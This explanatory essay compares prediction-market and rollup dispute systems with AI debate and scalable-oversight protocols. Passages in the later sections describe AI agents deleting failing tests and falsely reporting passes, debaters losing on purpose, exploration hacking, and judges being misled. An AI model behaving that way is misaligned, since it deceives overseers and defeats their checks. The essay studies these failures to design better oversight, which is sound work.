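By mid-May 2026, more than 1,150 Polymarket markets had been disputed that year, more than in all of 2025. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) also summarises a *Wall Street Journal* analysis of UMA's voters. The analysis found that at least 60% of active voters had links to Polymarket accounts, and that in about one in five disputes, at least one voter had a financial stake in the outcome. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power.

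Barron's (2026) found conflicts of interest more often. In 36 of 50 randomly sampled markets that UMA voters had settled over four months, some voters had active bets, and they always voted in line with those bets. Nobody can tell whether these votes were honest or self-interested, because someone who sincerely expects "yes" would both bet on it and vote for it. A trader known as Scout, who admitted to voting on markets where he had bets, told the *Journal* that the alternative was voters who had no conflict of interest but were "morons".

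The largest sums still depend on wording. In June 2026, bettors disagreed over a market that would settle as "yes" only if the United States and Iran reached a "permanent peace deal" by June 15. A memorandum announced by the two governments declared a permanent end to military operations but allowed 60 days to negotiate a final agreement. More than 99% of the voting power backed "yes" while the vote was under way, according to The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026).

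The market settled as "yes", and losing bettors threatened to sue. They also objected that the formal signing took place on 17 June, two days after the deadline. Ynet's *Bettors threaten lawsuit over Polymarket's Iran deal ruling* reports that one of them calculated that seven of the 565 voters had cast 50.3% of the votes, all for "yes". But "yes" received more than 99% of the votes, so those seven hardly overruled everyone else. The smaller holders either read the memorandum the same way or expected "yes" to win, and we can't tell which from the vote count.

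### The case for the voters

UMA's defenders can point out that these disputes are rare. UMA says that 99.8% of requests settle without a vote, and in August 2025 it said that about 1.3% of proposals were disputed. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) found 558 disputed events among 140,582 on Polymarket, or about 0.4%. The percentages differ partly because the first counts requests, the second proposals and the third events, and a first dispute on Polymarket doesn't lead to a vote.

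Most disputes also seem to be routine. More than 80% end in a ruling of "too early", according to Polymarket Guide's *Whitelist Address Standards*. For example, somebody might name the winner of a football match five minutes before it ends. But the figure overstates how many disputes are routine, since the first two votes on Zelensky's suit also ended in "too early".

An undisputed answer can also be wrong. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over disputed $200M Zelensky 'suit' market* describes a $217,000 baseball market that settled in favour of the Dodgers in July 2025, although the Astros had won 18–1, because nobody challenged the mistake. Disputes also involve a lot of money relative to their number. The 558 disputed events that Wen and colleagues counted had a combined trading volume of $972 million.

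Hart Lambur, UMA's chief executive, has argued that voters have a strong incentive to follow Polymarket's rules for the sake of the system's future. After another contested ruling, in 2024, he told DL News that the question had been ambiguous and that voters considered "no" the "least bad answer". This is a reasonable defence of the voters, who have to apply whatever question they receive, but it is less reassuring about the system, which makes a definite payout even when the question is unclear.

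### Vague questions for AI judges

AI debate is likely to have the same problem when a question depends on a word like "safe" or "misleading". Two debaters might agree on everything an AI agent did and disagree only about whether it was deceptive. Narrowing the dispute would then leave the judge to decide what counts as deception. This is an inference from the oracle disputes, but ambiguous questions also accounted for half of the general-knowledge errors that Kenton, Siegel and colleagues examined in their debates.

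An overseer should therefore define the important terms before the debaters commit to their answers. A definition written afterwards could decide the winner, as Polymarket's bulletin may have done in the Strategy market. But nobody can anticipate every borderline case. Wen and colleagues asked four AI models to predict from a market's rules and dates whether someone would dispute it. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

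Wen and colleagues conclude that unclear wording isn't a decisive cause of disputes. Their test is weak evidence for this, because no one can tell from a question's wording who will propose an answer too early, and a term that looks clear, such as "suit", can become ambiguous when someone wears a borderline one. The judge in a debate should therefore also be able to declare a question too unclear to decide, without losing reward for it.

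UMA can't stop anonymous bettors from buying tokens and voting on their own bets, but an AI developer can choose human or AI judges who gain nothing from either answer, test them on questions with known answers, and reward them for accuracy. A single wrong verdict also matters less in training, where it is one signal among many, than on Polymarket, where it usually decides permanently who gets paid.

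Wen and colleagues also tested AI models as judges with no stake in the outcome. They gave five models 259 disputed markets that had since settled and told them to search only for information from before UMA's decision. The best model, DeepSeek V3.1, agreed with the final outcome in 232 cases (89.6%), and the weakest in 185 (71.4%). Models can therefore often reproduce the voters' decisions, but the test doesn't show whether they judge more accurately. The 27 cases where the best model disagreed could include mistakes by the model, mistakes by the voters, or questions with no right answer.

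*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) proposes using models as a middle layer between automatic settlement and a human vote, and leaving truly ambiguous cases to people. Such models would have no bets to protect, but their training could still reward them, as voting rewards voters, for agreeing with people even when those people are wrong. This would happen if the models were trained to predict human verdicts, as Irving and colleagues suggested for debate.

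## What the challenger must be able to see

A challenger must be able to rerun the disputed computation, even if the referee never makes a mistake. On a rollup, this requires the starting state and every transaction since. Suppose a proposer posts the hash of a state in which it owns everyone's ether, but withholds the transactions. Nobody else can work out the correct state, because the hash doesn't reveal what went into it. Challengers therefore have no rival claim to post and can't answer the questions in a bisection. When the challenge period ends, the false state becomes final.

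*Fraud Proofs* (Al-Bassam, Sonnino and Buterin, 2018) studies the problem for light clients, programs, often on phones, that download only a short header for each block of transactions. They rely on full nodes, which download and check everything, to send them a fraud proof if a block breaks the rules. A block producer can prevent full nodes from making that proof by publishing the header and withholding part of the block. A few missing bytes are enough to hide an invalid transaction. If the producer releases them much later, the block turns out to be invalid, and the network has to undo later transactions that people had already relied on.

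### Why withholding leaves no proof

An invalid transaction is evidence that anyone can check, but a full node that couldn't download a block has no such evidence to show others. It can only warn them, and *Primer on data availability checks* (2019) explains why the warning doesn't even show who is at fault. Suppose a node sends a warning at noon, and by ten past anyone can download the data. The producer may have withheld the data until after the warning, or the data may have been available all along and the node lied or had a bad connection. Someone who first checks at ten past can't tell which happened, because the data and the warning are the same in both cases.

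A contract therefore can't reward true alarms without also rewarding false ones. Whatever it pays the watcher, it has to pay the same in both cases:

- If the watcher gains money, people can earn a living by raising alarms about data that is available.
- If the watcher neither gains nor loses, false alarms are free, and an attacker can overload the network by making everyone download data to check.
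- If the watcher loses money, a dishonest producer can withhold data, wait for the alarm, publish, and repeat this until the honest watchers give up.

Bonds in an ordinary rollup dispute avoid this problem because the one-step proof shows which side was wrong.

Withholding data can also protect attackers on the main chain from fines. Chains such as Ethereum deter attacks by fining validators who provably break the rules. *Accountable Safety for Rollups* (Tas, Adler and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack in which a rollup's users accept transactions from a main-chain block without trying to download its full data. The main chain later discards the block because the data is unavailable. New users then end up with a different history from the old ones, and nobody can prove which validators to fine.

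### Publishing the data first

The simplest remedy is to post all the transactions on the main chain, as Arbitrum One does on Ethereum. Ethereum accepts the data and the record of it together, so nobody has to decide later whether anyone withheld data. But posting data there is expensive, and has been the main cost of running a rollup.

Validity proofs don't remove the need to publish a block's data. A producer could prove that every transaction in a block is valid and still withhold the block. Al-Bassam and colleagues point out that users would then lack the hashes they need to prove what their accounts contain, and could permanently lose access to those accounts.

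Random sampling lets many small computers check that data is available without any of them downloading all of it. Each client requests a few randomly chosen pieces of a block and accepts the block only if it receives them all. Clients test the block themselves, so they don't have to rely on someone else to report missing data. On its own, though, sampling rarely detects a small amount of missing data. If a block has 1,024 pieces and the producer withholds one, 15 requests have only a 1.5% chance of including it.

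Erasure coding solves this by adding redundant pieces, so that a producer must withhold a lot of data to hide anything. Two points determine a straight line, so any two of four published points on a line are enough to recover the other two. Reed-Solomon codes do the same with curves that take more points to determine. Al-Bassam and colleagues arrange a block's data in a square of k rows and k columns, then use a Reed-Solomon code to double its width and height. Any k of the 2k pieces in a row or column are enough to restore the rest. To make even one piece unrecoverable, the producer must withhold at least (k + 1)² of the 4k² pieces.

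With k = 32, the original 1,024 pieces become 4,096, and the producer has to withhold at least 33² = 1,089 of them. A client that requests s different pieces finds a gap with probability

1 − (1 − 1089/4096) × (1 − 1089/4095) × … × (1 − 1089/(4097 − s)).

| Pieces requested | Chance of finding a gap with coding | Chance of finding one missing piece in 1,024 without coding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 26.6% | 0.1% |
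| 3 | 60.4% | 0.3% |
| 15 | 99.0% | 1.5% |
| 30 | 99.99% | 2.9% |

Fifteen pieces total about 3.6 kilobytes. Cutting the block into more pieces hardly changes the chance that s samples find no missing piece, which approaches (3/4)ˢ as k grows.

The method needs enough honest clients to collect, between them, the pieces full nodes need to rebuild the block. With k = 32 and ten requests each, it takes 561 clients to have a 99% chance of collecting enough pieces. A producer can answer the first clients in full and stop just before the network has enough pieces, which leaves those clients believing the block is available. Al-Bassam and colleagues suggest sending requests anonymously and in random order, so that the producer can't choose whom to fool. If the producer computes the redundant pieces wrongly, a full node can prove it with the pieces of a single row or column.

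*A Documentation of Ethereum's PeerDAS* (Wagner and Zapico) describes the sampling scheme that Ethereum's developers chose. The Fusaka upgrade was due to activate it on 3 December 2025, according to *Harder Than You Think* (2025).

### Trusting a committee with the data

Some rollups post only the hash of each batch and leave the data with a data availability committee, whose members promise to supply it to anyone who asks. *A Secure Sequencer and Data Availability Committee for Rollups (Extended Version)* (Capretto, Ceresa and colleagues, 2025) gives Arbitrum Nova as an example. Posting only the hash is much cheaper, but users have to trust the committee. If every member keeps a full copy, one honest member is enough to supply the data. *Cryptoeconomic Security for Data Availability Committees* (Tas and Boneh, 2022) mentions a scheme that saves storage by dividing coded data among the members,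 but it needs more than two thirds of them to be honest.

A dishonest committee can block withdrawals and demand a ransom. It can also work with a proposer to post a false result that nobody can dispute. Sampling doesn't help against such a committee, since its members can ignore the requests.

Tas and Boneh propose fining members who don't answer. A user first asks them for the data directly. If too few respond, the user pays a fee to post the request to a contract, and every member must then post an answer there before a deadline or lose some or all of its stake. This makes withholding provable because the contract records whether each member answered in time, while a watcher's alarm about a failed download has no such record to support it.

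Tas and Boneh also estimate the cost of bribing the members. They assume 300,000 members with 32 ether each at stake, figures they took from Ethereum's validators. An attacker would have to offer about 3,200 ether, worth $3.9 million in July 2022, to lower the chance that a single request succeeds from 100% to 99.9%. Smaller committees are cheaper to bribe. If the attacker already controls so many members that the rest can't supply the data, fining members won't make it available.

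Capretto and colleagues designed fraud proofs that let one honest party get an unavailable batch thrown out, even if the whole committee is dishonest. They proved in Lean that an honest player always wins these disputes. But a committee that posts only correct, available batches can still fail to run the rollup properly, for example by ignoring some users' transactions, and nobody can prove that to the main chain.

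### Plasma and the rush to withdraw

Plasma, a design that predates rollups (Poon and Buterin, 2017), kept nearly all data off Ethereum and left users to protect themselves. *Exit games for EVM validiums* (2023) describes a version called Plasma Cash, which tracks every coin separately. An operator runs the chain and posts one hash per block to Ethereum. The operator also sends each user the hashes that prove what happened to their coins in that block. If the operator stops sending them, the user can no longer prove that a coin is still theirs and unspent.

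The user then has seven days to start withdrawing to Ethereum, using the last proof they have. For another seven days, anyone can challenge the withdrawal, for instance by showing that the user had already spent the coin. Users therefore have to keep watching the chain and store the history of everything they own. *Minimal Viable Plasma*, a simplified design, likewise relied on users to leave as soon as they noticed any misconduct.

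When an operator withholds a whole block, all users have to withdraw at once and compete for Ethereum's limited space. This is the mass-exit problem, and better engineering can't fully remove it. In any Plasma system, an attacker can either force honest users to send large amounts of data to the main chain or force a user who wants to leave to send a large amount quickly, and the contract can't determine who is to blame.

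Plasma worked worst for applications more complicated than payments. A shared trading pool has no owner to watch over it the way a coin's owner can. Once data withholding starts, users have to treat every program's balances as corrupted, because nobody can verify how they changed (*why smart contracts are not feasible on plasma*). For users to withdraw from a consistent state, someone might have to publish the entire state on Ethereum, at a cost of many millions of dollars.

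Some users would even profit if the operator stopped publishing. *Exit games for EVM validiums* gives the example of a borrower who has locked up one ether, worth $2,000, against a debt of $1,000. When publishing stops, the borrower can wait. If the ether falls below $1,000, they abandon it along with the debt. Otherwise, they eventually repay the debt and reclaim the ether.

Rollups largely replaced Plasma because they publish the data, so users don't have to store it or rush to withdraw their funds. Validity proofs have revived some interest in Plasma because they prevent the operator from posting invalid blocks, although the operator can still withhold valid ones.

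### Evidence for an AI's claim

Someone who sets up a debate between AI systems also has to decide what the challenger gets to see. Suppose an AI agent reports that it has fixed a security bug and that all tests pass. A challenger could use several kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What the challenger could check | What remains open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sources the agent cites | Whether they exist and support the claim | What the agent read and left out |
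| Outputs of its tools | Whether the tests passed | Whether the tests were any good |
| Full record of its actions | Whether it deleted a failing test | Why it did so |
| Its hidden written reasoning | Whether it mentions a plan to cheat | Whether the text reflects what produced the action |
| The model's parameters and internal activity | Whether this model really gives this output | What the activity means |

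By inference, the comparison with rollups suggests that an overseer should arrange access to the evidence before the agent starts work. The developer's software can save sources, tool outputs and actions as they occur, and post a hash of each so that any later change can be detected. It can also record when each debater received each file. It would then be easy to identify who disclosed a file late, which is impossible on an open network because each computer has a record only of what it managed to download.

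This works if the overseer trusts the developer's records. An outside auditor who doesn't trust them is in much the same position as the user of a rollup with a data committee. Developers may have good reasons not to publish a model's parameters or its users' conversations, so they might give copies to several independent custodians instead. One honest custodian could then give a challenger the evidence, provided its copy is complete and not just what the developer chose to hand over.

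Erasure coding and random sampling could help an auditor confirm that a complete log is available, but they wouldn't help find a harmful action in it. If only one of a log's 1,024 entries shows the agent deleting a test, an auditor who reads 15 random entries will probably miss it. On a blockchain, sampling works because some full node then checks the whole block. An AI challenger would similarly have to check the whole log and show the judge the entry that records the harmful action.

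### What the debate protocols provide

Debate protocols differ in how much they let the opponent see:

| Protocol or experiment | What the opponent can use |
| --- | --- |
| Original debate (Irving and colleagues) | Everything the other side says in the debate |
| Cross-examination (Barnes and Christiano) | Answers from a saved copy of the other debater |
| Doubly-efficient debate (Brown-Cohen and colleagues) | The proposer's transcript, and equal access to the human-judgment oracle |
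| Prover-estimator debate (Brown-Cohen and colleagues) | The prover's claims and sub-claims |
| Mathematics training (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues) | The written solution, without the reasoning behind it |

Equal access to the oracle requires that both models predict human answers about equally well. If the proposer is much better at this, the opponent may fail to identify which step to dispute, even with the full transcript.

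In cross-examination, the saved copy can still give false answers when it can keep them consistent with the debater's later statements without access to those statements. Its answers also come from the same model, so they aren't independent evidence of what the model did.

A critic who sees only a written solution can do well in mathematics, where a complete proof contains everything needed to check it. The same critic would struggle with the agent's bug report, because whether "all tests pass" is true depends on events outside the report.

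### Debates about a hidden text

Early experiments on debate hid a text from the judge so that the debaters would know more than the judge did. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used hard comprehension questions about science fiction stories. Nineteen people, including twelve undergraduates from New York University's debate team, served as debaters and judges. Both debaters had the whole story, which averaged about 27,700 characters, and argued for different answers. The judge could see only their arguments and the passages they quoted, which in each round could cover at most about 1.8% of an average story.

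The software highlighted exact quotations, so the judge knew they were genuine. A debater could mislead by leaving something out, but the opponent had the same story and could quote the missing passage. In the consultancy condition, the consultant's assigned answer was wrong half the time. The consultant could write and quote twice as much per turn, to make up for the missing debater.

Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy. Debates were also about a third shorter than consultancies and used 61% as much quoted text. When judges got a consultancy wrong, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence in 52% of cases. The most common problem in debates that judges got wrong was that the honest side overlooked an important argument or passage, which happened in 46% of cases. Debaters with access to the evidence therefore didn't always find the right part of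 it. The two conditions were not perfectly matched, because the team added consultancy only in June 2023, four months after it began collecting debates.

Michael and colleagues found no difference between debate and consultancy when GPT-4 was the debater. Khan, Hughes and colleagues had more success with AI debaters on the same kind of questions in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). With debate, AI judges reached 76% accuracy and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% for judges who had neither the text nor a debate. Much of that gain could have come from reading quotations. A consultant can quote the text too, so the comparison with consultancy is a better measure of the value of an opponent.

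Results were less clear when researchers stopped hiding the text. In 2024, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy on every type of task they tested. Debate also beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but results for that comparison were mixed on the other tasks. In the 2026 mathematics experiments by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, the judge also had the whole problem, and training with a critic raised peak accuracy only slightly.

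The hidden-text experiments are therefore good evidence that an opponent can bring out facts a judge can't look up, but weaker evidence about cases where the judge has all the facts and can't follow the reasoning. Both debaters also had a complete and fixed text, much like a rollup challenger who has all the transactions. An overseer can give a challenger equally complete material for questions about documents and logs, but not for every question about a model.

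### Reasons that nobody can publish

Suppose a model recommends a supplier, and a challenger suspects that it chose that supplier because the user seemed to prefer it. If the developer published the parameters, the input and every random number used, the data would be fully available in the rollup sense, and anyone with enough computing power could confirm that the model produced this recommendation. But the challenger could not read the model's reason for the choice directly from that data.

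The model's written reasoning might mention the user's preference. If it doesn't, the preference may still have affected the output, because language models sometimes give misleading explanations of their own reasoning, as Michael and colleagues note. Researchers could study the model's internal activity instead, but they would have to argue about what a pattern in it means, and the judge would have no exact rule like a rollup's function F to decide who is right.

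This limits how far an overseer can copy Tas and Boneh's fines. A rule that a debater must produce an item by a deadline or lose works well for a test result, because the overseer can use a log to confirm that the result exists and a hash to confirm that it is genuine. If the same rule were applied to a model's reasons, the model would be rewarded for making up plausible ones, and the overseer would have no earlier hash to compare them with.

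An overseer can sometimes replace a question about an agent's reasons with one that can be settled from records. It may be impossible to establish whether the agent meant to deceive its user, but the overseer can check the log to see whether it reported a passing test after its tool had returned a failure. For the supplier recommendation, the developer could run the model again with the user's preference removed or reversed. If the recommendation changes with the preference, the challenger has evidence that both sides can reproduce. If it stays the same, the model may still have had another bad reason that nobody thought to test.

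## The assumption of one honest and capable challenger

Published evidence protects nobody unless someone honest checks it and acts. Rollup designers often shorten this assumption to "one honest validator", but it covers several conditions. Suppose a proposer posts a false result on a Friday. The contract will reject it only if there is a challenger who:

- exists, and would rather expose the false result than share in the profits;
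- has permission to challenge, if the contract keeps a list of approved parties;
- is watching during that challenge period;
- can compute the correct result, which takes the right software as well as the data; and
- can afford the bonds and transaction fees.

If nobody meets all five conditions, the false result becomes final.

Watching is fairly easy on Arbitrum. The Arbitrum Foundation's *AIP*, the proposal to adopt BoLD, says that every node checks posted results by default, and anyone can run one without a bond. But these nodes, which it calls watchtowers, can only flag a false result, and their operators still need money for bonds to dispute it. Nehab and colleagues therefore define "one honest player" as a unit of resources, not as a person. Following Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, they compare systems by how many players can take part (N) and how many of those must be honest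 (M). M should be as small as possible and N as large as possible. Limiting participation to an approved list can keep M at one, but it makes N small.

Outsiders also need to know exactly which program the contract uses to judge disputes. L2BEAT, a website that tracks and grades rollups, sets a requirement for this in *New Stage 1 requirements for L2 proving systems*. If an optimistic rollup's disputes start from a particular state of its fault-proof program, the project must publish the source code and explain how to regenerate the hash stored on Ethereum. Anyone can then confirm that the contract uses the published program.

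### Who may challenge

Arbitrum kept its list of approved validators for years because its old dispute protocol settled challenges one at a time, which let an attacker willing to lose one bond after another keep delaying a correct result. The list kept out such attackers, but also honest strangers. Nehab and Teixeira described the same dilemma in 2022. Developers either limited disputes to a small committee or required deposits that grew with the value at stake, and both approaches excluded most people.

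Some lists of approved challengers were so short that they gave almost no protection. In his talk *Real state of L2s*, Bartek Kiepuszewski said that many chains built with Arbitrum's software had working fraud proofs but very few approved challengers. Sometimes the only one was the proposer, who would have had to challenge its own false claim.

BoLD lets disputes run at the same time and limits how long they can take, which made it possible to open validation on Arbitrum One to everyone in February 2025. Its sister chain, Arbitrum Nova, adopted BoLD but kept its list of approved validators. When the Arbitrum Foundation wrote its proposal, Nova held about $46 million, compared with about $17 billion on Arbitrum One. Bonds as large as Arbitrum One's would have been a significant share of the funds on Nova, so few people would have had a reason to post them, while smaller bonds would have made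 it cheap to delay the chain. Arbitrum's documentation also advises other chains to adopt BoLD but keep their lists, partly because well-funded attackers might exhaust the honest side's resources.

Under *The Recategorization*, in force since 19 June 2025, L2BEAT counts an optimistic project as a rollup only if it has at least five approved challengers from outside the project. Projects that don't meet this requirement are classed as "Other". L2BEAT's reason is that a small set of challengers could collude with the proposer to make a false result final. Only Stage 2, the highest grade in L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework*, requires that anyone be able to challenge. L2BEAT had required the five outside challengers only at Stage 1 until it moved the rule down to Stage 0 in June 2025.

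Letting anyone challenge results is not enough if the rest of the system doesn't work. On Kroma, a rollup that shut down in June 2025, anyone who made a deposit could propose or challenge results. L2BEAT's *Kroma* page nevertheless lists the project under "Other" because its proof system was not fully functional. One of Kroma's two ways of proving a fault did not take the transactions posted on Ethereum as input, so a proof could rest on different data. A Security Council could also override the result of any challenge.

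### Losing on purpose

On an open system, a dishonest player can also undermine an honest challenger by posting the same claim and then losing on purpose. Suppose Alice and Mallory both post the correct final hash and Bob posts a false one. If Mallory defends the correct hash and deliberately gives a wrong midpoint, she loses and the contract rejects the correct result. To prevent this, the original refereed game makes every player defend their own claim, so Alice has to defend the hash herself even if others posted it too.

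This becomes a problem when an attacker uses many identities. Nehab and Teixeira explain why an ordinary knockout tournament fails, even though it would save time by letting an honest player beat 300 opponents in about nine matches. Two players with the same final hash will eventually meet, and the referee has no disagreement to settle between them. If the referee puts them on the same team, they may contradict each other about the midpoint, and the referee then has to settle disputes within the team as well. In the worst case, colluding players can force an honest one to prove every step of the computation, which saves the referee no work compared with running the whole computation.

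Nehab and Teixeira's solution is a stronger claim called a computation hash. Each party hashes the state after every step and arranges these hashes as the leaves of a Merkle tree. The root of the tree commits the party to the whole history of the computation. A dispute then works as follows:

1. Players who post the same root form a team, and the contract matches two teams with different roots.
2. Each team reveals the two hashes directly below its root. The contract hashes them together and accepts them only if the result equals the root.
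3. If the teams' left-hand hashes match, the dispute moves to the right half of the tree. Otherwise it moves to the left half.
4. The teams repeat this until they reach the first state on which they disagree, and the contract executes the step that leads to it.

Mallory can no longer give a false midpoint, because it wouldn't match the root. She could refuse to answer, but Alice or any other member of the team can answer for her. The contract eliminates the team only if all its members miss the deadline. If Mallory instead commits to a history with the correct final state but a false midpoint, her root differs from Alice's, so her defeat doesn't affect Alice's claim.

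The contract no longer has to identify who makes each move, so honest strangers can cooperate without trusting each other. BoLD, which uses the same kind of commitment, lets one validator take over if another drops out. An honest party must still be watching at all times, but it doesn't have to be the same one throughout.

Hashing the state after every step of a long computation would be very slow, so Nehab and Teixeira have players record only some states at first, then commit to more closely spaced ones within the disputed stretch. They tested this on a program that calculated electricity bills for 100 households in about 10 billion instructions. The players first recorded one state for every 16.8 million instructions, which raised the running time from 109 to 250 seconds on a single processor core. One honest player defeated 300 dishonest ones in a little over two hours, all running on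 the same 48-core machine.

When recorded states are widely spaced, players who agree on all of them may still disagree about what happened in between. Teams therefore have to split and commit again at each level of detail. Dave, the later protocol by Nehab and colleagues, avoids this by using a validity proof to check a larger final step. Players can then commit to a complete list of these larger steps at the start.

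### Committing to an argument

In the original form of debate, each side commits to an answer but makes up its argument as it goes. A debater with the right answer may argue badly or lose on purpose, and the judge may then reward the wrong answer. Nobody can take over for that debater as Alice can for Mallory, because its earlier statements do not determine what it should say next.

Some debate protocols fix part of the argument. Cross-examination makes it harder for a debater to change its story. In doubly-efficient debate with fixed human answers, the proposer writes out its whole transcript before the opponent picks a step. A developer could store a hash of that transcript and let any model defend it. Recursive debate commits the proposer to a few sub-claims at a time, much as a rollup player commits to widely spaced states and fills in the gaps later. In both cases, two parties may agree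 on the main points but disagree about the details. These comparisons with rollups are inferences, since the debate papers don't discuss sabotage by an ally in these terms.

Even a complete commitment would achieve less in debate than on a rollup. A rollup's computation has exactly one correct history, so an honest player always knows which root to post. In debate, a true answer can have many arguments for it, some of them bad. A saboteur could commit to the right answer and an argument that contains an obvious mistake. The judge should reject that argument, but the mistake wouldn't show that the answer is false.

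When an argument is defeated, an overseer could therefore reject only that argument and let other debaters submit different arguments for the same answer, much as a rollup keeps Alice's claim separate from Mallory's. This would also give dishonest debaters more chances to find an argument that fools the judge, so the overseer would have to limit the number of attempts.

### Copies with the same blind spots

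Adding honest challengers makes a rollup safer even if they all run identical copies of a correct program, because one of them is likely to be online when needed. Copies of an AI model are less useful because they may all miss the same error. Suppose each of five critics misses 10% of false answers. All five will miss only 1 in 100,000 false answers if their mistakes are independent, but 1 in 10 if they always make the same mistakes.

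Debate experiments often use one model on both sides. In the mathematics experiments by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, for example, a single model learned to write solutions and critiques. This makes the two sides about equally capable, which matters because, as Irving has pointed out, the opponent needs to know what the prover knows. A critic from another developer might have different blind spots but might also be too weak to follow the argument. An overseer may therefore have to choose between a capable critic and an independent one.

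Using the same model as proposer and challenger also resembles having an approved list of challengers that contains only the proposer. Zero-sum rewards are meant to keep the two copies from cooperating, but they work only if the model tries to win in both roles. Exploration hacking therefore threatens the honest-challenger assumption too.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested how capable the critic has to be. A strong model proposed a solution, and another instance of the same model, the critic, decided whether to agree. A weaker model from the same developer then judged whether the solution was correct. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, all with answers that a program could check. For comparison, the judge also ruled on solutions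 that the proposer had defended without a critic.

The team scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. A judge that approved every solution from Claude Opus 4.6 would have been right about 61% of the time but scored 38 out of 100. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later post by the same team, added mathematics problems. The table gives the scores from that post.

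| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Solution only | With proposer's defence | Debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 90.6 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 77.3 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 83.3 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 79.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 73.9 |
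| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 69.0 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 74.6 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 57.5 |

On logic and code, debate clearly helped three of the five pairings and had no significant effect on the other two. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only if two conditions hold. The critic must be better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than a judge who sees only the solution, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. It isn't enough for the model to be better at checking solutions than at producing them, since this was true of all five pairings.

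Where debate helped, it did so mainly by making judges approve wrong solutions less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points compared with hearing only the proposer. Adding a second speaker on the proposer's side did not produce the same benefit on the programming tasks, so the gain did not come simply from using more computation. The critic's opening statement was enough, and rebuttals made no measurable difference. The size of the gain depended on the judge's instructions, and a simpler prompt reduced it from 14 points to 7 for the larger Qwen pairing on code.

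In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge also became less careful. The team reviewed a sample of verdicts for signs that the judge had worked through the problem itself. Among gpt-oss-20B's correct verdicts, the share with such signs fell from 82% without a critic to 31% in full debates. For Qwen3-4B, it fell from 67% to 53%. Because both problems occurred in both pairings, the experiment can't show whether either one alone would have made debate fail.

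The mathematics results also depend on what debate is compared with. As judge, gpt-oss-20B scored about six points higher when it saw a debate than when it saw only the proposer's defence. But it did just as well when it saw the solution with no defence, so the critic seems only to have undone the harm from one-sided persuasion. Qwen3-4B did worse in full debates than when it saw the solution alone.

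Judges also seem to have trusted the critic too much. On code, when the critic was wrong, the recall of the Qwen3.5-35B judge (the share of cases it identified correctly) fell from 0.875 to 0.466. Some of this drop is probably because critics tend to be wrong on harder problems, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that much of the benefit came from judges deferring uncritically to a better classifier. The same judge's 98% checking rate in full debates doesn't rule this out, because it covers only verdicts that turned out to be correct, not cases where the critic misled the judge.

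The team also suggests that critics and judges from the same family may share failure modes. This remains a conjecture because they had not yet tested pairs from different families. The critics mostly erred by approving wrong solutions, which could result from either shared blind spots or excessive leniency.

A commenter on the post objected that the method "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", because the critic was free to agree. The experiment therefore shows what an honest critic can add if it is capable enough, but it doesn't test whether competition makes a critic honest. Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring the gap between critic and judge on the intended tasks before relying on debate. Measuring it requires some tasks with known answers, and an overseer would have to assume the result holds for the rest.

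Oversight may also become harder as the gap in capability between the overseen model and its overseer grows. In *Scaling laws for scalable oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues studied this using four games, which were debate, Mafia, a search for backdoors in code, and wargames. They measured the gap on the Elo rating scale from chess. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate had the highest success rate of the four at a given gap, but success declined in every game as the overseen model grew stronger.

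The two studies concern different gaps in ability. A critic must be more capable than the judge to add anything useful, but oversight becomes less reliable when the system being overseen is much more capable than its overseer. Elasky and colleagues always used a critic as strong as the proposer, so they did not test what happens when the proposer is stronger. A rollup has no equivalent problem because an attacker with a supercomputer gains no advantage in a bisection over an honest challenger whose ordinary computer can run the program in time.

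### Doing without the opponent

Chen and colleagues avoid the need for an honest opponent by having a single prover convince the verifier. They argue that debate makes doubtful assumptions, namely that both models are equally able, that they have a real incentive to oppose each other and that one of them is truthful. Their simplest protocol for robust computations works like this:

1. The prover carries out the whole task and records every question that needs human judgement, along with the answer. It puts these records in a Merkle tree and sends the verifier the root.
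2. The prover gives a short cryptographic proof that it knows a set of records matching the root, and that the task leads to the claimed result if the recorded answers are right.
3. The verifier picks some of the records at random. The prover reveals them, and the verifier puts the same questions to people and compares the answers.

Like a computation hash on a rollup, the root makes the prover commit to all its answers before it knows which ones the verifier will check, so it can't adjust them later. But no opponent looks for mistakes, so the verifier has to find them by chance.

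This works if the task is robust, which means that the result stays the same when at most a fraction ε of the human answers are wrong. A false result therefore requires a larger fraction of wrong answers. The verifier checks 2/ε recorded answers, which leaves at most a 14% chance of missing all the wrong ones. With ε at 1%, it has to ask 200 questions, whether the task involves ten thousand human judgements or a billion. Asking about 460 questions would reduce that chance to 1%.

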